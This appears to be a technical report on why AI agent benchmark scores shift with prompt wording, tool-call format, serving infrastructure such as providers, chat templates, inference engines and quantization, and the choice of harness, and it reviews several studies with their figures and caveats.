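One molecule question asks for the number of heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), and one of the tools counts them. Qwen3-8B called that tool under four of the five wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, which shows the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms in prose, ran out of tokens without making a tool call and got the answer wrong. When the prompt contained the count, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

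To see how general this is, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each change in accuracy into a part that comes from calling more or less often and a part that comes from being more or less accurate once the model has called or not. The first part is

C(w) = ½ (c − c\*) [(a1 − a0) + (a1\* − a0\*)],

where the starred values are pooled over all five wordings. The call share of a pair is the covariance of D_ab with C_a − C_b, divided by the variance of D_ab. In the worked example above it is exactly 1, because only B's calling changed. In the experiment it was 0.94 for molecules, 0.75 for graphs and 0.57 for music, but below 0.1 for tables and mathematics.

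Another test supports this explanation. The researchers tested three of the models with half of the molecule tools' reports replaced by wrong answers. The models called the tools as often as before, but the number of comparisons with a wider spread than direct answers fell from 10 of 12 to none. The formula predicts this, because when a call no longer helps much, a1 is close to a0 and it hardly matters how often a model calls.

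Tool use varies with wording partly because some models seem to take an instruction about output format literally. In molecules, graphs and music, one of the five wordings ends by telling the model to respond with only the option letter. On graphs, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in nearly every run under one wording and in fewer than a third under another. Removing the clauses about output format shrank the gap between its highest and lowest call frequency from 69 percentage points to 9. A model that skips the tool because it was told to write only a letter is arguably following instructions, so wordings that are equivalent without tools may differ in meaning when tools are available.

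The clause explains only part of the variation, though. Removing it made little difference to how much Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 varied, and 7 of the 12 molecule comparisons still had a wider spread with tools. An evaluator also couldn't solve the problem by dropping one bad wording, because the six models barely agreed on which wordings led to more calls (0.13 at most on a scale where 1 is full agreement). Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) saw similar disagreement without tools in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of Small Language Models with Blueprints*. On one reasoning task, GPT-4o-mini did better with worked examples before the task description, while Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini did better with them after it.

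### What native calling fixed

Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B also ran with native function calling. For molecules, all three called a tool in every run under every wording. The number of comparisons with a wider spread than direct answers fell from 10 of 12 to none for molecules, from 6 of 9 to none for music, and from 4 of 9 to 1 for graphs.

Native calling helped less where a tool returns only an intermediate result, such as one row of a table or the value of an expression. In 4 of 9 table comparisons, the spread was still wider with native calling than with reasoning, down from 6 with the text loop. All four involved Mistral-Small-24B, which called a tool in 28% to 90% of runs depending on the wording. In mathematics, the text loop had widened the spread in none of the three comparisons for these models, but native calling widened it in two. Both involved Qwen3-8B, whose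 call frequency ranged from 24% to 84%.

Rewording a tool description can also make models call tools consistently, without the native format. In a separate test of Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B with prompted calls, one rewritten description of the molecule tools also reduced the count from 10 of 12 to none, while another left it at 9. With the first description, all three models called the tools in at least 94% of runs on average, which suggests that consistent calling matters more than the format that produces it.

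### Does size protect a model?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also compared Qwen models of different sizes. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, in each model's call frequency between the wording with the most calls and the wording with the fewest. Sizes are total parameters.

| Model | Graphs | Molecules | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 1 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 43 | 34 |
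| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99 | 97 | 98 |

In the Qwen3 generation, the two small models behaved differently depending on the wording, while the models with 14 billion or more parameters mostly didn't. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the table and from the previous generation, varied more than any of them. It called a tool in at most 3% of runs when the prompt asked for the bare letter, and in at least 61% under each of the other wordings. Without the output clauses, it called a tool in every run. Its instability therefore came from how it handled one kind of instruction, which training can change without changing the model's size.

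The larger Qwen3 models aren't stable in every domain. In mathematics, every comparison with a wider spread involved Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose accuracy varied by 36 points across prompt wordings.

Results from tests without tools look more favourable to large models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions from ARC (school science) and MMLU. Sensitivity to the prompt fell steadily with parameter count within a model series, and was lower in dense models than in mixture-of-experts models, even when they had similar active parameter counts.

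Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which varied most in the tool experiment, was the least sensitive of the 50 models. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. For their main results, Qin and colleagues changed only details such as letter case and separators, and the models had no tool to call. Their metric also doesn't measure accuracy directly. It breaks the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words, then calculates how much the important contributions change between two prompts, on a scale from 0 to 2. These contributions often change considerably even when the answer stays the same. A low value suggests internal stability, but it doesn't show whether a model will skip a tool when told to write only a letter.

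Even on tasks without tools, the evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt wording. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, the largest with at least 405 billion parameters, on 19 scientific reasoning problems that were rewritten by, for example, paraphrasing them, reordering the facts or adding a business context. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable, with 79.6% of its responses unchanged in meaning. With so few problems, this is weak evidence that larger models are more sensitive to wording, but it is a reason not to assume that they are less so.

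### How firm the tool results are

Noise between runs alone doesn't explain the reversals. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated several full sets of runs, no pair's spread changed by more than 0.02 in the multiple-choice domains or 0.04 in tables. The smallest increase they counted as a wider spread in molecules was 0.09.

The choice of wordings is a much larger source of uncertainty. The researchers' main test treats the questions as a random sample but the five wordings as fixed. When they resampled the wordings as well, only 6 of the 37 wider molecule comparisons held up. These five wordings therefore affect the comparisons, but the size of the effect with another five is unknown. Doubling the number of wordings for three models increased the typical molecule spread by a factor of 2.88 with tools and 1.12 for direct answers. A spread can't shrink as wordings are added, so figures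 from studies with different numbers of wordings aren't comparable.

The paper lists other limits. Three of the six models ran with reduced numerical precision, only three had native runs, and all the wordings were in English. The study included domains other than music only if an early check showed some effect of wording, so the results can't show how common the problem is. The molecule and graph tools also give the answer directly, whereas a coding agent rarely has a tool that fixes the bug.

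Reasoning models may also behave differently. The team ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. When they switched it on, the share of molecule runs in which the model called a tool fell from 84% to 12%, because it mostly worked out the answer itself. Many current agents use reasoning models, and the study does not establish how stable comparisons between those models are.

### A prompt edit that rivals training

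The wordings so far were meant to be equivalent, but an evaluator's prompt often also contains advice. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited BFCL's default system prompt by hand and reran Qwen3-4B on the benchmark's multi-turn questions. They also trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct tool calls.

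| Qwen3-4B on BFCL | Multi-turn score | Single-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 22.7 | 83.9 |
| Edited prompt | 37.2 | 84.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 39.4 | 84.8 |

The prompt edit added 14.5 points to the multi-turn score, while changing only the random seed moved such scores by at most about 3 points. Liu and colleagues don't specify which prompt the trained model used. If it used the edited prompt, training added only 2.2 points beyond the edit. If it used the default, training added 16.7 points, about as much as the edit.

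The edited prompt contains four new instructions. The first tells the model to stop and summarise once a call has done what the user asked, and to ask for missing information. The second tells it to check each tool's required fields. The other two cover splitting up complex requests and recovering from errors. In single runs, the first two alone raised the score from 22.9 to 36.0, and all four raised it to 37.5. Printing the default prompt twice to match the length of the full edit gave 23.6, so the extra length didn't help.

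However, those controls don't separate the effect of the wording from that of the call format. The default prompt asks for calls as a bracketed list in Python style and forbids any other text. The edited prompt, as printed in the paper, asks for a JSON object between tags, the format used in Qwen3's chat template. Some of the gain may therefore come from a more familiar call format. Repeating the default prompt can't test for this because the copy keeps the old format.

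The edit's effect is large enough to change a ranking. Liu and colleagues list Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, beside scores from the official leaderboard, where xAI's Grok 4 scores 33.9 on the multi-turn questions. Qwen3-4B trails Grok 4 by 11 points with the default prompt and leads it by 3 with the edited one. But nobody tested Grok 4 with the edited prompt, so the 3-point lead compares scores obtained with different instructions.

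*SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026) tested twelve prompting strategies on mobile app development. The success rate was 10% with the baseline prompt and with each of the four best alternatives, but 4% with the prompts labelled "Comprehensive" and "Context Rich". The gap is about three tasks, and repeated runs of one unchanged agent differed by one task, so this is only weak evidence that long prompts can hurt.

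### Is the sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise a serious objection to much of the older evidence. They argue that the fault was often in the scoring rather than the models. Many benchmarks identify a model's answer with a rigid rule, such as matching a text pattern or comparing the probability of each option. A new prompt wording can lead the model to phrase a correct answer differently, and the rule then marks it wrong.

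Hua and colleagues ran seven models with 12 prompt templates on six question-answering benchmarks and scored most of the answers twice, once by rule and once with another language model as judge. The judge saw the question and decided whether the response matched the reference answer. They then measured how well the model rankings agreed between templates, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, agreement rose from 0.30 with the rule to 0.92 with the judge. On MATH, where the rules can recognise equivalent formulas, agreement was already 0.96 with the rule, so high agreement doesn't always require a judge.

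Part of the reported sensitivity was therefore a scoring error, though how much depends on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, agreement for the same four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still changed a lot. The headline figure of 0.90 for that benchmark also includes three commercial models, which widen the range of ability and make the order easier to preserve. Human annotators also checked a sample of answers from one model on each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, the wording changed whether it was right, although such changes can cancel out in an average.

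The wording of a judging prompt can also change which answer a language model prefers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared pairs of answers under two versions of the prompt, and their majority preference changed on 2 and 3 of 10 questions, respectively. The test was small, and the task was harder than the one in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where the judge had a reference answer and changing the judge made almost no difference.

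Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found both effects in the same experiment. On graphs without tools, they first used a common shortcut, reading each answer from the probabilities of the four option letters at the start of the response. Reading it at an answer line instead cut the median spread from 0.25 to 0.05, as Hua and colleagues would predict. The change made almost no difference for molecules and music, however, and the wider spreads with tools remained when the researchers read every answer at the answer line. Correct scoring can't recover an answer that the model missed because it never called the tool.

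For the same reason, the objection applies only partly to agent benchmarks. A program that scores a task by inspecting a database or running a test suite does not parse answer text. The objection does apply to benchmarks such as GAIA, which compare a short final answer with a reference. A similar problem can occur in prompted calling, where a new wording may lead a model to write its calls in a layout that the parser misses.

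Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, provide the clearest evidence from tasks scored by outcome that prompt wording can change which model wins. They reworded the standard instructions of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in 29 ways. For example, "Put a book in sidetable" might become a question or a request for a novel on the end table. Every model's success rate fell, by 21% to 52% of its original value. Qwen3-14B did slightly better than Mistral-Small-3-24B with the standard instructions (82.1% against 80.7%) but worse with the reworded ones (60.1% against 63.8%).

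The largest changes affected agents that their developers had trained on the standard instructions. One 7-billion-parameter agent beat Qwen3-14B by 13.7 points on those instructions but by only 1.7 on the reworded ones. Two other agents, built on the same base model with different training methods, swapped places. One led the other by 10.2 points on the standard instructions and trailed it by 1.1 on the reworded ones. Although that final deficit is tiny, the loss of the lead is substantial.

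Synonyms caused most of the drop in performance. In a separate quiz, the 7-billion-parameter agents matched nearly 80% of the synonyms to the right object, yet during the task they often walked past a book when asked for a novel. An agent can't rule out that there is a "novel" in the next room, so these rewordings make the task itself somewhat harder.

The evidence from the benchmarks described earlier in this report is less detailed but supports the same conclusion. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on five casual rewordings, written by GPT-4o, of each task in GAIA and in a 26-task subset of τ-bench. The models handled simulated tool failures and renamed data fields well but differed widely in how much accuracy they lost to rewording. Larger models, with size inferred from product tier, generally lost less.

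Some of those rewordings changed more than the style. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings asks directly about Paris, so the model has less to work out. The robustness measure is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so it would not show any gain from such help.

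Wording can matter even after a successful tool call. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) gave five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the output of a tool call, which was sometimes wrong, and measured how often each model kept a correct answer it had given earlier without the tool. The models' ranking was not the same under all three wordings of the instructions. Qwen2.5-7B kept its correct answers most often under the standard wording and least often under one of the paraphrases. Getting every model to call the tool wouldn't have prevented this, because they all already had its output.

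## Serving the model: endpoints, providers, chat templates and quantization

Even after the evaluator has chosen the tools, call format and wording, requests and replies can pass through software from several organisations between the harness and the model. Any piece of that software can change what the model reads or what the harness receives, and the benchmark usually records the resulting errors as failures by the model.

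### From request to tokens

A request to an open model through a hosted service passes through these steps:

| Step | Job | Typical fault | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client library | Packs messages and tools into a request | Omits earlier reasoning | Poor planning on long tasks |
| API endpoint | Sets which fields a request can have | Has no field for earlier reasoning | The same |
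| Aggregator | Forwards the request to one of many providers | Drops a setting | Equal scores at every setting |
| Provider | Runs the model and sets usage limits | Refuses requests or caps output | Empty or cut-off replies |
| Chat template | Turns messages and tools into tokens | Leaves out a marker | Prose in place of a call |
| Inference engine | Computes the reply, token by token | Applies a hidden default | Fluent text, lower accuracy |
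| Numerical precision | Sets how exactly the weights are stored | Too few bits | More wrong calls, unfinished runs |
| Output parser | Turns text into a structured call | Misses a valid call | Missing or malformed calls |

An evaluator who hosts the model doesn't use an aggregator or a provider but has to configure everything below them. For a closed model, the developer usually runs everything from the endpoint onwards, and outsiders can't inspect it.

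Many of these faults produce no error message. *Ekka* (2026) classified 70 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular inference engines. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored worse on standard benchmarks. Price doesn't reveal differences in service either. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that providers of the same open model charged similar prices but differed more in context length, supported protocols and error handling.

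### Changing only the provider

In December 2025, Epoch AI ran five open models through a range of providers and kept everything else constant. Each model answered the GPQA Diamond science questions four times per provider, and GLM-4.6 also did τ-bench's retail tasks. All the models' scores varied with the provider, though by different amounts. Epoch traced the differences to several kinds of error:

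- **Refused requests.** Some providers returned rate-limit errors, especially for GLM-4.6 through the aggregator OpenRouter. Because Epoch scored these errors as failures in this trial, they lowered those providers' scores substantially.
- **Short outputs.** Some replies came back empty or cut off below the token cap, and some providers applied a lower cap than they advertised. GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, so Epoch dropped providers that didn't allow enough.
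- **A lost setting.** OpenRouter didn't pass the correct reasoning effort to Amazon Bedrock, so GPT-OSS 120B performed the same at all three levels.

Rate limits depend on how busy a provider is, and evaluators can remove most of their effect by waiting and retrying. The lost setting is harder to detect because every reply looks normal, and evaluators can find the problem only by comparing levels. The τ-bench result is harder to interpret because the same provider served both the agent and the simulated customer, so a fault on either side could lower the score.

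Providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Benchmark organisations want to test a model as soon as it comes out, which is when its serving bugs are most common.

### Reasoning that the model never sees again

Epoch also cites two endpoint effects that vendors reported. OpenAI measured a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when it used its Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions API. *Migrate to the Responses API* says the prompt and setup were the same. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a τ-bench task set.

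MiniMax (2025) gives a more specific cause than the choice of endpoint. Its M2 model reasons between tool calls and works best when it can read its earlier reasoning. The standard Chat Completions format has no field for sending that reasoning back, so many harnesses drop it.

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (successor to τ-bench) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
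| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 |

MiniMax has since added a reasoning field to its own version of the Chat Completions endpoint, so a harness can use that endpoint without the loss. A model can still lose points on an endpoint that supports reasoning if the harness doesn't send the reasoning back.

Large closed models can lose points in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 2D puzzle games, when run in the official harness. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead. OpenAI published only the combined gain, so each setting's share is unknown. OpenAI and MiniMax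 both have an interest in showing that the harness caused the low scores, but both give a plausible mechanism.

### Comparing providers with the developer's own API

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, built a public test for this kind of problem after users complained about unreliable tool calls. As Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains, the test sends the same 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API. It has two measures:

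```
trigger agreement = 2PR / (P + R)
schema accuracy   = valid calls / all calls
```

*P* is the share of the provider's calls that it made on requests where Moonshot's API also made a call. *R* is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider matched with a call of its own. The first measure therefore covers when the model calls a tool, and the second covers whether the call follows the schema. These are some of the November 2025 results for Kimi K2 0905:

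| Service | Trigger agreement | Calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (reference) | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM (self-hosted) | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Groq's calls were all valid, but it often differed from the reference in when it made them. A perfect schema score may also be a poor measure of the model. Moonshot's API uses constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. Six of the 14 outside deployments scored between 72% and 76%, probably because they didn't use constrained decoding.

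Trigger agreement doesn't measure correctness, because the reference can be wrong too. When Moonshot reran the tests on its own API, the results agreed only 84% of the time on average, so the pass mark is 80%. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the average agreement was 76% and the pass mark is 73%. Moonshot also competes with the providers it grades, although it has published half of the test requests so that others can check the results.

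In 2026, Moonshot expanded the test into the Kimi Vendor Verifier. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users reported to wrong decoding settings, so the verifier first checks that a provider enforces the right temperature and similar parameters. It then runs five benchmarks, including the tool-call test, SWE-bench, and a mathematics test with long answers, which expose faults that don't show up in short ones. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

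### A missing marker and a discarded call

The table shows vLLM's results after an engineer debugged it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Kimi K2 produced only 218 valid calls in the first run, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. In 3,705 of the 4,000 requests, the model stopped without calling a tool.

The main fault was in how vLLM used the chat template. Kimi's template ends the prompt with the marker that opens the model's turn only if the server passes a particular option. For security, vLLM passes only options that the template function names explicitly, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM therefore dropped the option without a warning, so the model continued the text instead of answering. The engineer found the fault by applying the template outside vLLM and sending the finished text to a lower-level endpoint, which made most of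 the failures disappear.

Two smaller faults remained. When an earlier message had no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt. The parser also required call labels such as `functions.search:2`, so it discarded an otherwise valid call labelled `search:2`. After the fixes, 1,007 of the model's 1,325 calls were valid. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools missing from the current request, which constrained decoding would have blocked.

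A parser fault can change scores on a full agent benchmark just as much. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), gpt-oss-120b first scored 42% on SWE-bench Verified, although its developer had reported 62%. When the model was sampled at high temperature, the harness's parser misread some of its calls as empty or as calls to nonexistent tools. The resulting errors led the model to use turns repairing calls that had been correct. Fixing the parser raised the score to 64.6%.

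Sometimes the serving software rejects a request before the model runs. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, tested nine small models on Ollama, a program for running models locally. Ollama rejected native tool requests for Phi-3 and Gemma 3 because their templates lacked a flag for tool support. The harness saved each rejection as an ordinary reply, so a simple count would give these models a score of 0%. The same weights ran in llama.cpp, another engine. With the tools described in the prompt, every reply from Gemma-3-4B was a valid call, though it tended to stop responding after the first one.

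Raw replies help separate these cases. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) treats a model's native call syntax in the visible text as a likely parser fault, because the model wrote a call that the server failed to convert.

### Hidden defaults in the engine

The inference engine can change scores even when the model calls no tools. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines and a reference library, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% in the reference library and 61.9% in Ollama.

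Most of that gap came from two Ollama defaults. One penalises repeated tokens, which hurts long reasoning, and turning it off raised the score by 11.7 points. The other adds an extra start token to the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Qwen3 4B's template uses no start token, and its scores on the same problems varied by less than half a point across all the engines.

When every model ran on the same engine, the ranking matched the reference library's in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception involved two models separated by five questions out of 198. Comparisons across engines are riskier, because a default setting that lowers one model's score by nearly 12 points may not affect another's at all.

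### Fewer bits per weight

Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, and local users often download a 4-bit version by default.

In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran Granite 4.2, a 3.7-billion-parameter model, at four levels of precision on 18 tasks in two harnesses, Mingbird (their own) and pi. Scores range from 0 to 1. A run that exceeded its time limit scored zero, except in the last column, where pi gets credit for files it had written before time ran out.

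| Bits per weight | Mingbird | pi | pi, with unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.029 |
| 3.63 | 0.458 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 4.85 | 0.822 | 0.493 | 0.854 |
| 6.50 | 0.860 | 0.568 | 0.855 |

Going from 6.50 to 4.85 bits lowered scores by at most 0.08, well under the 0.23 by which a harness's average moved between reruns elsewhere in the study. Below 4.85 bits, scores fell sharply in both harnesses. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) found a similar collapse in three models on Polish tool-use tasks and advises against going below 3 bits. The two thresholds may well be the same, because the file that Wang and Huang measured at 3.15 bits is labeled 2-bit.

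Quantizing a model to 4 bits can make it call tools less reliably without significantly changing its benchmark score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of six models on τ²-bench and found no significant change in any final score. Gemma-4-31B, for example, scored 66.7% on telecom support tasks with 16-bit weights and 65.4% with 4-bit weights. But the share of its calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of those calls named real tools that only the simulated customer could use.

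The score barely moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per run, which usually left the model time to recover. When Jang and colleagues recalculated success from the logs with a limit of two failed calls, the gap grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. They didn't rerun the model under the tighter limit, which would be a more direct test. Model size didn't predict the effect, since errors rose slightly but significantly in Qwen-3.5-27B and not in the 9-billion-parameter version.

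Other studies also find that the performance loss from quantization varies by task. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), Dong and co-authors found in 2025 that 4-bit weights lowered performance by 1% to 3% on workflow generation and tool use but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *QuantClaw* (2026) reports that the loss varied strongly between tasks for six models with 9 to 744 billion parameters.

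The scoring rule can change which quantized version of a model looks better. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recover when a tool temporarily fails. Under one prompt, the 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B led by 17.5 points when each version was scored only on the tasks it could complete without a fault. The two versions tied on the tasks that both could complete without a fault, and the 8-bit version led by 28.3 points on the full set of tasks.

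### When a serving fault looks like a size effect

Small open models often run on the evaluator's machine, at reduced precision and with default settings. Large closed models usually run on their developer's servers, where the developer maintains the chat template, the parser and any constrained decoding. When the two groups are compared, most serving faults therefore tend to affect the small models.

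Suppose a closed model scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified through its developer's API. It would lead gpt-oss-120b by 28 points with the faulty parser and by about 5 with the corrected one, so most of its apparent advantage would come from a few lines of code in the harness.

Serving can also distort comparisons within one model family. Tang and Zheng found that, with Ollama's native tool requests, Qwen2.5-Coder's average rate of valid calls was 23% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 60% for the 14-billion-parameter model. When they added a tool list and a call format to the prompt, the rates rose to 82% and 80%, respectively. Eight runs per model on a single task are not enough to establish which model is better, but the results show how easily a default setup can produce an apparent size effect.

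The bias can also affect large models, such as Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b, and closed ones, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Quantization can favour smaller models, because larger ones may need more compression to fit into memory. In Wang and Huang's main comparison, the two smallest models ran at 8-bit precision and the larger ones at 4-bit, because those were the default downloads.

The most direct check is to reproduce a score the developer has published, using the same weights, before comparing the model with others. Epoch AI does this with third-party APIs and describes it as laborious and costly. This works only if the developer has published enough of its setup for others to copy.

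## How much the harness moves a score, measured against reruns and model changes

A harness can change a score even when the server relays every request and reply intact. Two papers from 2026 measured this effect, and their results appear to conflict. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that, among frontier models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that swapping one production harness for another usually changes about as many task outcomes as rerunning the tasks with nothing changed.

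### The case that the harness matters more

Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare two variances of the score B(M, H):

```
HV(M) = variance of B(M, H) over harnesses, for one model
MV(H) = variance of B(M, H) over models, in one harness
```

They argue that HV is often comparable to or larger than MV when tasks take many steps and the models are about equally capable.

Public leaderboards seem to show that changing the harness can move a score more than changing the model. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard harness, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in the standard one. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a coding harness and 34% in a general-purpose one. Different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so the paper also reports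 a controlled experiment.

They took GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 and ran each in three harnesses of their own on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 steps:

- **Minimal** keeps the whole history in the context, describes its tools at length, returns raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call.
- **Improved** summarises old steps to stay under 32,000 tokens, shortens the tool descriptions, retries failed calls and returns structured errors.
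- **Full** adds a self-check after each step, detection of repeated actions, validation of the output and the ability to roll back to an earlier state.

Each score in the table is the average of two runs, in percent.

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 59.0 | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 4.22 |
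| HV | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

HV averages 18.48 and MV averages 2.37, a ratio of 7.80. The leading model changes with the harness in six of the paper's nine comparisons (three pairs of models across three pairs of harnesses).

In the logs, models using the Minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke tests that had been passing. The Full harness caught more failed edits and incomplete fixes before the model submitted them. These differences may explain why scores rose.

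### What the grid can support

The same nine scores allow a fuller breakdown, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues define but do not report for their grid. Total variance is the sum of a model effect, a harness effect and an interaction, the part that belongs to particular pairings:

```
total = model + harness + interaction
19.04 = 0.56  + 16.67   + 1.81
```

Nearly all the variance comes from gains that the three models share. Every model scored higher in Improved than in Minimal, and higher again in Full. As with prompt wording, a shared gain can't change which model wins; only the interaction between harness and model can. That interaction is three times the model effect here, although both are small. The published ratio doesn't separate the interaction from the other effects, because both of its averages include it (18.48 = 16.67 + 1.81, and 2.37 = 0.56 + 1.81).

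The model effect was bound to be small because the team picked three models with almost equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (44.6 to 45.4) but designed the harnesses to differ. Replacing Kimi K2.6 with a model that scored 20 points below GPT-5.4 in every harness would lower the ratio from 7.80 to about 0.2. Leaving out the Minimal harness instead would lower it to 3.3.

The thesis applies only to models of comparable ability, so choosing similar models is consistent with it. But the result then follows largely from that choice, because if models score alike, most of the remaining variation has to come from something else. The authors say that a grid with MV above HV would refute the thesis, but they acknowledge that they have no test of comparability that is independent of the harness. A defender could therefore always reply that the models in such a grid weren't comparable.

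Six reversals in nine comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems. If two models swap order in just one of the three harnesses, that counts as two reversals. This is the most any pair of models can produce, so six is the maximum for the three pairs. Two of the six reversals depend on GPT-5.4 trailing Kimi K2.6 by half a point in the Improved harness, which is one attempt in 200. A score near 58% on 100 tasks has a sampling error of about 5 points. Using the same tasks for every combination of model and harness cancels some of that error, but margins between 0.5 and 5 points still can't establish an order. The gains from Minimal to Full are much firmer because all three models improved, by 8.5 to 13 points.

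The two runs in each of the nine cells differed by no more than 1 point, which is oddly close. In a 2026 study by Bjarnason and co-authors, which Liu and Han cite, reruns of a single setup on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. If that figure applies to runs of 500 tasks, two runs of 100 tasks should typically differ by almost 4 points. A replication is therefore desirable.

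### The rerun as a yardstick

Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses that people use for everyday work. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with file tools, long system prompts and automatic summaries of the history. The much simpler mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell and doesn't manage the context.

They divided SWE-bench Verified into its 45 hardest tasks and 447 others, of which 445 could be scored. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each model solved, with reruns after the comma.

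| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

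Each harness scores highest on two models, and two harnesses tie on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses score within 1.5 points of each other, and none of the differences is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Liu and Han also counted the tasks that one run solved and another didn't. On the hardest tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a harness swap and 26% for a model swap. The harnesses also showed no consistent strengths on particular tasks. For the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which one harness solved a task and another didn't in both runs. The same harness solved the task both times in 5 of these cases, and the harness that solved it changed between runs in the other 7.

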